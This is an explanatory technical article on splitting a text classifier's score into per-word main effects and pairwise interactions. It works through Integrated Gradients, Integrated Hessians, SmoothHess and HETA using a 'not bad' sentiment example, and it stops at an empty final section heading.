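# Separating main effects from pairwise interactions when explaining a text classifier

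## What does it mean to separate a word's own effect from its interactions?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, or spam and other emails. Modern classifiers are usually neural networks. Software first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has an embedding, a long list of numbers adjusted during training, and the network passes these embeddings through its layers. It then produces a raw score for each category, called a logit, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. A choice between two categories needs only one logit. A logit of 0 for "positive" means a probability of 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as the logit increases and falls towards 0% as it decreases.

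People who build or use such a classifier often want to know which words produced the score. Feature attribution methods give each input feature (here, each word) a number, its share of the score. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), a paper on dividing scores among groups of features, says these numbers are useful but don't reveal the network's logic beyond the importance of single features. In its example, negation in a sentiment classifier should appear as a joint effect of the negating word and the word it modifies. If no such effect can be detected, the paper concludes, "the network needs fixing".

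Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, compared two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence. A convolutional network trained from scratch predicted a negative one with 97.6% confidence. The paper's method, Integrated Hessians, assigns a value to every pair of words. In DistilBERT, the pair "not" and "bad" had a positive value even though "bad" is a negative word. In the convolutional network, most of the pair values were negative, including the one for "movie" and "bad".

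Separating a word's own effect from its interactions means dividing the score into one part for "not", one for "bad", and one for the two together. With only two words the arithmetic is short, but it still involves choices.

### Four scores for "not bad"

Any attribution needs a point of comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that people assign blame in the same way, by comparing an outcome with what would have happened if the cause had been absent. A network has no built-in way to represent an absent word, so the analyst has to supply a baseline, a reference input that stands for "no information". They suggest a black picture for images and embeddings made entirely of zeros for text. No real word has an all-zero embedding, and they concede that the result is not a valid input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words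 small embeddings, so a zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Other baselines give different numbers, which is one reason why Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, maintain that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

A hypothetical classifier reads the two-word review "not bad" as two tokens, one per word. The analyst runs it four times, once for each combination of real and baseline embeddings for the two words. The logits below are invented round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

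| Words present | Logit for "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 50% |
| "not" alone | −0.5 | 38% |
| "bad" alone | −2 | 12% |
| "not bad" | +1 | 73% |

The stand-alone effect of a word is the change in the output when that word goes from baseline to its real value and everything else stays at baseline. For "not" it is −0.5 − 0 = −0.5, and for "bad" it is −2 − 0 = −2. Both words, then, lower the score when they occur alone. If their effects simply added up, "not bad" would have a logit of −2.5 and a probability of about 8%. The actual logit is +1. The gap between the two is the interaction:

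$$1 - (-0.5) - (-2) + 0 = 3.5$$

The 3.5 is easier to interpret as the change in the effect of "bad" when "not" is present. Adding "bad" to an empty input changes the logit by −2, while adding it to an input that already contains "not" moves the logit from −0.5 to +1, a change of +1.5. Swapping the words gives the same difference, since "not" changes the logit by −0.5 alone and by +3 next to "bad". Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, explains predictions on tabular data by comparing each feature's effect alone with its effect in context, and calls the difference the interaction effect. (Oh averages over many background examples instead of using one baseline.) A feature whose effect changes sign in context is labeled "reversed". Both words in "not bad" would get this label, provided the analyst considers the −0.5 effect of "not" alone large enough to matter.

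For larger groups of words the same bookkeeping goes by the name of the Möbius coefficient, also called synergy. Write $v(S)$ for the output when only the words in the set $S$ are present. The coefficient of a group is what the group adds beyond everything its smaller subgroups already account for, and for a pair $i, j$ it is

$$m(ij) = v(ij) - v(i) - v(j) + v(\emptyset)$$

where $\emptyset$ is the empty set, meaning that all words are at baseline. Adding up the coefficients of a set and of all its subsets gives back the output for that set. Here that reads 0 − 0.5 − 2 + 3.5 = 1. As Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, explain, the Möbius coefficient is the only measure with this property.

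Reporting all the coefficients is impractical for long sentences because their number doubles with each additional word. "This movie was not bad" has 32 subsets of words, and a twenty-word sentence has more than a million. Fumagalli and colleagues note that so many numbers are hard to interpret, and calculating them also takes a lot of computation. In a sentence longer than two words, the pairwise Möbius coefficient of "not" and "bad" describes how they interact when all the other words are absent. The same four-way comparison can give a different result when the rest of the sentence is present, because a third word may change how the two combine.

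### An interaction is a departure from additivity

The standard example of an interaction is a product such as $x_1 x_2$, where the effect of one variable depends on the other. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) uses a broader definition that includes any non-additive effect of several features on an outcome. It gives the example of $\sin(x_1 + x_2)$, which contains no product but can't be written as a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. The same holds for ReLU, the function that neural networks use to replace negative values with zero, when it acts on a sum of features. A network built from such functions will have interactions nearly everywhere, most of them presumably unrelated to anything a linguist would recognise.

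Whether effects add up also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Berrington de González and Cox (2007) discuss this for medical risks, where the probability scale can be preferable because differences in probability correspond to numbers of people. The 3.5 above is an interaction on the logit scale only.

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) distinguishes interactions, which concern how features behave inside a predictive model, from correlations, which are relations between the features themselves. "Boring" and "plot" may often appear in the same reviews, but they do not interact if the classifier adds a fixed amount to the logit for each, whatever else the review contains. "Not" and "bad" could be statistically unrelated across a collection of reviews and still interact strongly in the classifier. Correlations do influence what a network learns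 in training, so they can help explain where an interaction came from.

With a fixed baseline, the measured interaction doesn't depend on how often the words occur together, because the four scores come from running the model on four inputs, however common or rare those inputs are. Fumagalli and colleagues work this out for a linear model with two features. When a fixed baseline replaces the absent feature, the interaction is exactly zero. When the analyst instead averages over the values that the absent feature tends to take given the present one, the same model has an interaction term whenever the features are correlated, because the meaning of "absent" has changed.

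The confusion is more serious when the question is how well features predict an outcome in the world. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, construct two situations. In the first, the outcome is the sum of two independent features. In the second, the features correlate at 0.5 and the outcome also contains a sizeable product term. In both, each feature alone explains half of the variation in the outcome, and the two together explain all of it. In the second situation, the product makes the pair more informative and the correlation makes the features partly redundant, and these effects cancel exactly. Measuring how well every subset of features predicts the outcome therefore would not distinguish the two situations.

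### Integrated Gradients

Most attribution methods for neural networks use gradients, which training software computes with little computation, instead of running through subsets of words. The gradient of the logit with respect to an input number is its slope, or how fast the logit changes as that number changes a little. For a linear model, the slope times the distance from the baseline is exactly the feature's contribution. For a nonlinear model, this product can be badly wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a method that uses only the slope there assigns $x$ no contribution, although $x$ is responsible for the entire rise.

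Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), is to collect the slope all the way from the baseline to the input. For a function $f$, input $x$ and baseline $x'$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves along a straight line from the baseline ($\alpha = 0$) to the input ($\alpha = 1$), so all the features change in step. The integral is the average slope along the line with respect to feature $i$, and multiplying it by the feature's change from baseline to input gives the feature's attribution. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true value. A word's embedding consists of many numbers, so the analyst adds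 up their attributions to get one figure for the word.

IG attributions always sum to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline, a property called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this property gives the attributions' size and sign their meaning. An attribution of +0.7 then stands for 0.7 units of logit out of that difference. Completeness is also a practical check, since attributions that don't add up to the difference suggest that the sum approximating the integral used too few points.

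Applying IG to "not bad" requires more than the four scores, because the straight line runs through inputs in which both words are partly present. Let $a$ be the degree to which "not" is present, from 0 (the zero baseline) to 1 (its full embedding), and let $b$ be the same for "bad". The simplest function that passes through all four scores is

$$f(a,b) = -0.5a - 2b + 3.5ab$$

Its coefficients are the two stand-alone effects and the interaction. The slope with respect to $a$ is $-0.5 + 3.5b$. Along the straight line, $a$ and $b$ both equal $\alpha$, so this slope rises linearly from −0.5 to +3, averaging +1.25. The slope with respect to $b$ is $-2 + 3.5a$, which rises from −2 to +1.5, averaging −0.25. IG therefore gives "not" +1.25 and "bad" −0.25, which sum to 1, as completeness requires.

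Each word gets its stand-alone effect plus half of the interaction, which is −0.5 + 1.75 for "not" and −2 + 1.75 for "bad". Completeness alone does not require this split. If "not" is added first and "bad" second, the score changes by −0.5 and then +1.5, which also sum to 1. In the opposite order, "bad" gets −2 and "not" gets +3, which again sum to 1. The four scores don't determine the split either. A network whose output between the corners followed $-0.5a - 2b + 3.5a^2b$ would have the same four scores, but IG would give about +1.83 to "not" and −0.83 to "bad".

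### What one number per word leaves out

"Not" alone lowers the score, and "bad" alone lowers it by two full units. Somebody who sees only the IG values, +1.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad", would naturally conclude instead that "not" is a favourable word for this classifier and that "bad" hardly matters. The IG values are not wrong, since IG is only meant to divide the total of +1 among the words. They are misleading about the words by themselves because the interaction is large compared with that total, and IG can only include it in the individual words' values.

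A second classifier, with logit $1.25a - 0.25b$, has no interaction, so "not" always raises the logit by 1.25 and "bad" always lowers it by 0.25. For "not bad", IG gives "not" +1.25 and "bad" −0.25, the same attributions as for the first classifier, even though only the first has something like a rule for negation. Butler and colleagues make the general point that an interaction between features cannot be detected from the attributions alone. Here, running both classifiers on "bad" alone would tell them apart, since the first has a logit of −2 and the second −0.25.

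It is harder to say how often this matters in practice. Oh looked at pairs of features with almost the same score under SHAP, a widely used attribution method, and asked whether both features also acted in the same way, for instance both independently or both only in combination with others. On eight real datasets, between 45% and 57% of these pairs were labeled as acting differently. The data were tables, not text, and the labels depend on thresholds that the analyst sets, so the percentages may not carry over to sentences. It would be surprising, though, if language were much more additive than tabular data. In their conclusion, Sundararajan and colleagues list interactions between input features among the things they had not addressed.

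### "Main effect" in statistics

The terms "main effect" and "interaction" are much older than neural networks. They come from the analysis of variance, a set of statistical methods developed around agricultural field trials. Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, credits the statistician R. A. Fisher with developing the idea of interaction in experiments that combine several treatments. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, illustrates the simplest case with a trial on peas. The total yields were 317.3 with no fertiliser, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen alone raised the yield by 47.8 and potash alone lowered it by 9.8. Their combined effect was 28.2 less than the sum of their separate effects. This is the same four-way comparison as for "not bad", with fertilisers in place of words.

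Yates defined the main effect of nitrogen as the average of the response without potash (47.8) and the response with it (19.6), which is 33.7, rather than as the response to nitrogen alone. Applied to the classifier, that definition gives "not" a main effect of +1.25, the average of −0.5 and +3, and "bad" a main effect of −0.25. These equal the IG attributions. The match depends on the product form of $f$, in which each slope changes evenly along the line, so its average is the midpoint of its two extremes. Yates also uses a different convention for the interaction, halving the difference, which would turn 3.5 into 1.75.

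Averaging made sense in a field trial because a farmer may or may not apply potash and wants to know what nitrogen does across both cases. The case for averaging is weaker for a single sentence, where "not" is already present. Later authors have also used "main effect" differently. Fumagalli and colleagues define a version of the analysis of variance with a fixed baseline, in which the main effect is the stand-alone effect. "Bad" then has a main effect of −2, whereas Yates's definition would give −0.25. Janizek and colleagues use the term for a third quantity, what remains of a feature's IG attribution after they subtract its interactions with all the other features.

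## How does Integrated Hessians compute the split?

In "not bad", the two words interact because the slope for "bad" becomes more favourable as the input contains more of "not". Second derivatives measure this kind of change, and the Hessian is the table of all a function's second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$, written $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$, is the rate at which the slope for feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ changes. A diagonal entry is the rate at which a feature's slope changes with the feature itself, which is curvature rather than interaction.

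### The Hessian at the input

The simplest way to use these derivatives is to compute the Hessian at the sentence and take the off-diagonal entries as interactions. Janizek and colleagues call this the input Hessian and describe it as the natural extension of using the plain gradient to measure importance. For the function $f(a,b) = -0.5a - 2b + 3.5ab$, the mixed second derivative is 3.5 everywhere, which exactly matches the interaction calculated from the four scores.

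It stops working when the model saturates, meaning that its output has levelled off. Suppose a review consists of the words "terrible" and "awful", and either word alone lowers the logit from 0 to −3. Both together also give −3, because the classifier is already as negative as it gets. The separate effects add up to −6 and the actual change is −3, so the interaction is +3. One function that behaves like this, with $z = a + b$ for the combined presence of the two words, is

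$$f = -3(2z - z^2)\ \text{ for } z \le 1, \qquad f = -3\ \text{ for } z > 1$$

The full review has $z = 2$, which is far into the flat part. Every first and second derivative is zero there, so the input Hessian shows no interaction.

Janizek and colleagues demonstrate the same failure with a small network trained on XOR, a function that is high when exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. The network was flat at all four combinations, so its Hessian was zero at each of them. IG also failed, giving both features an attribution of zero when both were on, just as it did when both were off. With both features on, Integrated Hessians (IH) gave +5.48 for each diagonal entry and −5.48 for each off-diagonal entry. These four entries sum to zero, as they should, because the output with both features on equals the output at the baseline.

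Integrated Gradients (IG) addresses the plain gradient's saturation problem by accumulating gradients along the line from baseline to input. Integrated Hessians accumulates second derivatives along the same line, and it determines how much weight each point should get by applying IG twice.

### Applying Integrated Gradients to its own output

IG's formula gives an attribution for any input, so an attribution is itself a function of the input, and IG can divide up that function like any other.

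For "not bad", the IG attribution of "not" at any degrees of presence $a$ and $b$ is

$$\phi_{\text{not}}(a,b) = -0.5a + 1.75ab$$

At $a = b = 1$, $\phi_{\text{not}}$ equals the earlier +1.25. Applying IG again divides this value between the two words. The slope of $\phi_{\text{not}}$ with respect to $b$ is $1.75a$, which averages 0.875 along the line, so 0.875 of the attribution of "not" is due to "bad". The slope with respect to $a$ is $-0.5 + 1.75b$, which averages 0.375, so the other 0.375 is due to "not" itself. The same steps for "bad", whose attribution function is $-2b + 1.75ab$, give the rest of the matrix.

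| | "not" | "bad" | Row total (IG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | +0.375 | +0.875 | +1.25 |
| "bad" | +0.875 | −1.125 | −0.25 |

The four entries sum to 1, the difference between the logit for "not bad" and the baseline logit. The pair's two off-diagonal entries total 1.75, half of the 3.5 interaction. The other 1.75 is split equally between the two diagonal entries, so each is 0.875 higher than its word's stand-alone effect.

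The general derivation follows the same two steps. Write $\Delta_i = x_i - x'_i$ for the distance from baseline to input in feature $i$, and $\Delta$ for all these distances together. In this notation, the IG formula reads

$$\phi_i(x) = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha\Delta)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The next step is to differentiate $\phi_i$ with respect to a different feature $x_j$. Changing $x_j$ by a small amount moves the point $x' + \alpha\Delta$ by only $\alpha$ times that amount, because the point lies only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the input. This brings a factor $\alpha$ into the integral:

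$$\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial x_j}(x) = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \alpha\, \frac{\partial^2 f(x' + \alpha\Delta)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

IG for feature $j$ requires this slope at every point $x' + \beta\Delta$ on the line, with $\beta$ running from 0 to 1. At such a point the distance from the baseline is $\beta\Delta$ instead of $\Delta$, so $\Delta_i$ becomes $\beta\Delta_i$ and the point inside the integral becomes $x' + \alpha\beta\Delta$. Multiplying by $\Delta_j$ and integrating over $\beta$ gives the off-diagonal entry:

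$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \Delta_i\Delta_j \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f(x' + \alpha\beta\Delta)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta \qquad (i \neq j)$$

On the diagonal, $j = i$, and the factor $\Delta_i$ in front of the attribution now depends on the variable of differentiation. The product rule then adds a term containing first derivatives:

$$\Gamma_{ii}(x) = \Delta_i \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha\beta\Delta)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\,d\beta \;+\; \Delta_i^2 \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f(x' + \alpha\beta\Delta)}{\partial x_i^2}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

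The journal article by Janizek and colleagues mistakenly prints a mixed derivative with respect to $x_i$ and $x_j$ in the last term. Butler and colleagues give the correct form.

The first-order term is essential because a linear classifier's second derivatives are all zero. Without the term, the classifier's whole matrix would be zero, even though its words have effects. With the term, each diagonal entry for any additive model equals the change that the feature produces by itself, and all the off-diagonal entries are zero.

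Butler and colleagues describe the construction more compactly by treating attribution as an operator, a rule that turns one function into another. If $A_i$ turns a model $f$ into the IG attribution of feature $i$, then the entries of the IH matrix are $A_iA_jf$. It follows easily that the order of the two operators doesn't matter and that each row of the matrix sums to the IG attribution of its feature. The product $\alpha\beta$ appears because going a fraction $\beta$ of the way to the input, and then only a fraction $\alpha$ of that shorter distance, leads to the point $\alpha\beta$ of the way along the original line.

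Applying the operators a third time gives a number for every combination of three features. Butler and colleagues tried this on a model fitted to 500 noisy samples from a known function with products of two and three variables, and the attributions recovered the function's structure. Each further application multiplies the number of entries by the number of features, so five words have 25 second-order entries and 125 third-order ones.

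### Which part of the path counts most

The double integral looks as though it covers a square, but the model enters it only at points $x' + \alpha\beta\Delta$, and all of these lie on the one straight line from baseline to input. Replacing $\alpha\beta$ by a single variable $u$ makes the weighting visible. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that their product is at most $u$ is $u - u\ln u$. The derivative of this expression, $-\ln u$, is the density of the product. The formulas then become

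$$\Gamma_{ij} = \Delta_i\Delta_j \int_0^1 (-u\ln u)\, \frac{\partial^2 f(x' + u\Delta)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,du \qquad (i \neq j)$$

$$\Gamma_{ii} = \Delta_i \int_0^1 (-\ln u)\, \frac{\partial f(x' + u\Delta)}{\partial x_i}\,du \;+\; \Delta_i^2 \int_0^1 (-u\ln u)\, \frac{\partial^2 f(x' + u\Delta)}{\partial x_i^2}\,du$$

Integrating the two weights over successive fifths of the path gives these shares:

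| Part of the path | Share of weight on second derivatives | Share of weight on first derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (nearest the baseline) | 17% | 52% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 28% | 24% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 27% | 14% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20% | 7% |
| 0.8 to 1 (nearest the sentence) | 7% | 2% |

Ordinary IG gives each fifth of the path 20% of the weight. IH's weight on second derivatives is zero at both ends of the path and highest at $u = 1/e$, a little over a third of the way from the baseline to the sentence. Its weight on first derivatives is highest at the baseline and falls to zero at the sentence. The input Hessian is computed only at the sentence, where IH gives no weight to either derivative.

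This weighting is why IH detects the interaction in "terrible" and "awful". The mixed second derivative of that function is 6 until $z$ reaches 1, halfway along the path, and zero afterwards. Multiplying 6 by the weight in the first half gives about 0.89 for each of the two off-diagonal entries, or 1.79 for the pair, compared with an interaction of 3 in the four-way comparison. But the weighting is awkward for text because the matrix depends mostly on the network's behaviour at faint mixtures of baseline and sentence. These mixtures don't correspond to anything a person would type, and the network may behave differently on them than on real reviews. If a network combined two words only when both embeddings were almost at full strength, the curvature responsible would fall in the last part of the path and have little effect on the pair's entries.

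The total weight on second derivatives is 1/4, which is why each off-diagonal entry gets a quarter of 3.5. In a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point using its derivatives, the second-order term has a coefficient of 1/2 instead. When the Hessian is constant, the missing quarter is in the first-order term of the diagonal entries, since the slopes in that term also change along the path. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use a Taylor expansion to predict how a language model's output changes when an analyst replaces one internal activation with another, rather than to split a score among words. In their experiments on smaller models, a stepwise second-order correction predicted the change in output better than IH on all nine tasks, by 1.5% to 13.9%.

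### From integrals to numbers

A computer replaces the double integral with a sum over a grid. With $k$ values of $\alpha$ and $m$ values of $\beta$, the sum that Janizek and colleagues give for an off-diagonal entry is

$$\hat\Gamma_{ij} = \frac{\Delta_i\Delta_j}{km} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\sum_{p=1}^{m} \frac{\ell}{k}\cdot\frac{p}{m}\cdot \frac{\partial^2 f\!\left(x' + \frac{\ell}{k}\frac{p}{m}\Delta\right)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

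The first-order term on the diagonal is computed the same way. Usually $k = m$, so the number of samples is a perfect square. Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 samples were generally enough and about 50 often sufficed, though larger models and inputs required more. They used 256 for DistilBERT, or 16 values of each variable.

The analyst can use completeness to check whether the grid has enough points, because all the entries should add up to the output on the sentence minus the output on the baseline. For "not bad", the printed sum with a 16-by-16 grid makes each off-diagonal entry 0.99 instead of 0.875, and the whole matrix adds up to 1.45 instead of 1. With a 7-by-7 grid, the total is 2.07. The errors arise because the sum uses the right-hand end of every interval, which shifts the points towards the sentence. They are large relative to the total because large positive and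 negative parts mostly cancel. Using the midpoint of each interval instead gives exactly 1 for this function, even with a single point. Midpoints generally won't give an exact total for real networks, but the placement of the points can clearly matter as much as their number.

The grid also repeats work because many products are equal, such as $\tfrac{2}{16}\cdot\tfrac{6}{16}$ and $\tfrac{3}{16}\cdot\tfrac{4}{16}$. The 256 combinations give only 97 different points on the line. An implementation could compute the Hessian once at each of these points, or evaluate the single integral over $u$ directly.

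A correct total is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the individual entries are accurate, because errors can cancel. Since each row sums to the IG attribution, an analyst can also get the diagonal entry by subtracting the row's off-diagonal entries from that attribution, without using the diagonal formula. But the total will then be right whenever the IG values are right, even if the off-diagonal entries are wrong. Computing the diagonal separately avoids this problem. Butler and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with 100 points per integral. They calculated the first-order attributions directly and by summing two versions of the second-order matrix, one from the Hessian formulas and one from applying the attribution operator twice, and found approximate agreement.

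### Time and memory

Janizek and colleagues timed several interaction methods on a five-layer network with 128 units per layer. Each method computed every pairwise interaction for 1,000 inputs, using models with 5, 50 and 500 features. One method, the Shapley Interaction Index from game theory, evaluates a pair of features across all possible subsets of the others. Even an approximation with 200 random samples could not finish the 500-feature case, which would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours. The 2020 preprint states more directly than the published article that IH was slower than existing methods with few features, and that its advantage appeared as the number of features grew.

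The speed advantage comes from hardware as much as from the algorithm. Janizek and colleagues calculate that IH needs on the order of $kd^2$ passes through the network for $d$ features and $k$ points on the path, compared with about $d^2$ for some simpler methods and about $2^d d^2$ for an exact Shapley calculation. Although IH needs more passes than the simpler methods, it was faster on large inputs because standard software can compute a Hessian in parallel on a graphics processor, while the other methods run the model separately for each pair.

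The Hessian is much larger for language models than for the models in the timing test. DistilBERT represents each token by 768 numbers, so a single token has more inputs than the largest model in that test. The five words of "this movie was not bad" have 3,840 inputs and a Hessian with about 15 million entries at every point on the path. At 128 tokens, the Hessian has nearly 10 billion entries and would need about 39 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The sample code for *Path Explain*, the method's software package on PyPI, processes 32 samples at a time for attributions but only one at a time for interactions, with the comment that "the hessian is rather large".

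An analyst who wants one number per pair of words doesn't have to store the full table. A Hessian-vector product multiplies the Hessian by a chosen list of numbers without constructing the Hessian itself. The software computes the gradient, multiplies it by the list to get a single number, and then differentiates that number. According to Zhang and Wang, this takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary backward pass, the step that computes a gradient. They measured a factor of 2.8 on Pythia-410M, a small language model. If the list contains one word's change from baseline to real embedding and zeros for all the other words, the result is enough to fill in that word's whole row at that point on the path. Five words at 256 points therefore take 1,280 products, and 128 tokens at the same number of points take almost 33,000. That is feasible for one sentence but slow for a large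 collection.

### Networks with kinks

The derivation requires the network to have continuous first and second derivatives. ReLU networks don't meet this condition because they are piecewise linear. They divide the input space into regions where the slopes are constant, so the second derivatives are zero inside the regions and don't exist at the boundaries.

Such a network can still have strong interactions. A single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, so its output comes entirely from the combination. The interaction occurs at the kink, where the mixed second derivative is undefined. Everywhere else that derivative is zero, so the off-diagonal formula gives zero. The diagonal formula also misses the kink. The diagonal entries come to about 0.15 each, and the matrix sums to 0.31 instead of 1.

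The solution in Janizek and colleagues is to replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, SoftPlus, after training and only for the purpose of the explanation. The article prints it with a sign error that would make it decrease as $z$ increases. The correct form, which also appears in Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, is

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_c(z) = \frac{1}{c}\log\left(1 + e^{cz}\right)$$

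Here $c$ controls how sharp the bend is (the papers call it $\beta$, which is already in use for the path). As $c$ increases, SoftPlus approaches ReLU. Its second derivative is a bump centred on ReLU's kink, with a height of $c/4$ and an area of 1, so the bump gets taller and narrower as $c$ increases. In the example, the kink lies halfway along the path. Each of the two off-diagonal entries is 0.169 with $c = 10$ and approaches 0.173 as $c$ increases.

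A sharper bend makes the bump narrower, so the grid needs more points. A grid with too few can miss a narrow bump, or land on it and overestimate it. For a network with a single SoftPlus unit, Janizek and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of points needed. The bound is proportional to $d\,c^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error, so halving $c$ cuts it to a quarter. There is no such theorem for deeper networks, so they tested two networks with random weights, one with 5 hidden layers and one with 10, on inputs with 100 features. Reducing $c$ from 20 towards 1 made the completeness error shrink faster as they added points, and the effect was stronger in the deeper network.

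Smoothing too much is also a problem, because the explanation then describes a different function. For the unit above, the four-way comparison gives an interaction of 1 with ReLU, 0.86 with SoftPlus at $c = 10$, and 0.24 at $c = 1$. Checking completeness can't reveal this, since the entries add up to the smoothed network's output. Janizek and colleagues cite a proof that the replacement changes outputs and first-order attributions very little, but this depends on $c$ being large enough for the network. It is sensible to compare the smoothed and original networks on the input with different words removed, as well as on the full sentence.

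SoftPlus also smooths only the kinks from ReLU. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, has kinks too, and the convolutional network that Janizek and colleagues compared with DistilBERT contains a max-pooling layer. The second-derivative terms would miss interactions that arise at those kinks unless the analyst smooths that layer as well. In Janizek and colleagues' plots, the colour scale for pair values ends at 0.0015 for the convolutional network and at 0.4 for DistilBERT. Unsmoothed kinks could partly explain the difference, but the two networks differ in so many other ways that it is hard to tell.

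DistilBERT needs no replacement because it uses GELU, which multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. GELU resembles a rounded ReLU, and its first and second derivatives are continuous, so IH can explain the network that made the prediction rather than a smoothed copy. Zhang and Wang note that softmax, the function that produces attention weights, is also smooth, and that normalization layers are smooth except where their input has zero variance. An all-zero embedding has zero variance, so if a zero baseline feeds straight into a normalization layer, the path starts at a point where the layer is not smooth. Software usually adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. This keeps the derivatives finite but can leave them very large near the baseline, where IH gives first derivatives the most weight.

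### Second-order information without a path

Torop and colleagues object that SoftPlus gives only coarse control, because it smooths each unit inside the network separately and the combined effect is hard to predict. Their method, SmoothHess, leaves the network unchanged and smooths its output. It averages the output over random points near the input, drawn from a normal distribution, and uses the Hessian of this averaged function. The width of the distribution determines the size of the neighbourhood.

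Averaging the Hessians at the random points would not work for a ReLU network, since nearly all of them are zero. Torop and colleagues instead extend Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions, to show that gradients are enough. If $\delta$ is the random shift and $\sigma^2$ its variance in every direction, the entry for features $i$ and $j$ is

$$H_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta_i\,\frac{\partial f(x + \delta)}{\partial x_j}\right]$$

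where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over random shifts. The entry is positive when shifting feature $i$ upwards tends to go along with a higher slope for feature $j$. In practice the software draws many shifts, computes one gradient for each and averages the products. Each product still has $d^2$ entries, and Torop and colleagues warn that this becomes expensive for large images, for which $d^2$ is around 10 billion. That is about the same as for 128 tokens in DistilBERT.

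One experiment compared both kinds of smoothing on a network trained to reproduce a multiple of $x_1x_2$, with a different multiplier in each quadrant of the plane (5, 3, 12 and −10). Where the quadrants meet, a smoothing method that treats all directions equally should give the average multiplier, 2.5. SmoothHess did so at every neighbourhood size except very small ones, while the SoftPlus Hessian passed through 2.5 only briefly as its sharpness varied. On three image datasets, SmoothHess combined with a smoothed gradient also approximated the network around an input more accurately than the SoftPlus versions in all 18 settings. None of these experiments involved text.

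SmoothHess is more accurate locally, but it does not split a score, because it has no baseline and its entries need not add up to a difference in output. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ with both words present, the off-diagonal entry is about 0.02 when $\sigma$ is 0.25 and 0.21 when $\sigma$ is 0.5, because the narrower neighbourhood barely reaches the kink. The interaction relative to the baseline is 1 in both cases. The diagonal entries are curvatures, so a word with a purely linear effect has a diagonal entry of zero, however strong that effect is. SmoothHess describes the effect of small changes to the current input and does not measure a word's main effect relative to its absence.

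Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use second derivatives for yet another purpose. Their method is for language models that generate text one token at a time, and it scores how much each earlier token contributed to the next one. The score of a token is

$$\text{gate} \times \left(\beta \cdot \text{curvature} + \gamma \cdot \text{information loss}\right)$$

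The gate measures how much attention flows from the token to the position of the prediction. Information loss is the change in the predicted probabilities when the analyst masks the token. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 in the experiments. For the curvature, the software multiplies the Hessian of the predicted token's log-probability by random vectors of +1s and −1s and adds up the absolute values of the results. It uses Hessian-vector products, so it never builds the full Hessian. To save more computation, the default version uses a low-rank approximation of the Hessian within windows of 512 tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, Pramanik and colleagues computed second-order terms only in the last six layers.

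They argue for including curvature because it remains informative where gradients vanish. This is true at a peak or in a valley, where the slope is zero but the function still bends. But one of their own examples, the function $\log(1 + e^z)$ for very negative $z$, is a plateau, where the first and second derivatives shrink towards zero at the same rate, so the Hessian is no more informative than the gradient.

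The curvature term does not isolate interactions either. In Pramanik and colleagues' formula for estimating it, the random vectors cover only the token's own embedding, and the software also keeps only that token's part of the result. Curvature between different tokens therefore drops out, although the definition in their appendix includes it. In both versions, the absolute values remove the signs, so a token that reverses its neighbour's meaning could get the same score as one that reinforces it. The final output is one nonnegative number per token, with no entry for a pair such as "not" and "bad". These numbers approximately add up to the change in log-probability only if interactions between tokens are negligible, so they cannot be used to separate a token's main effect from its interactions.

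## Which axioms motivate the split, and do they determine it?

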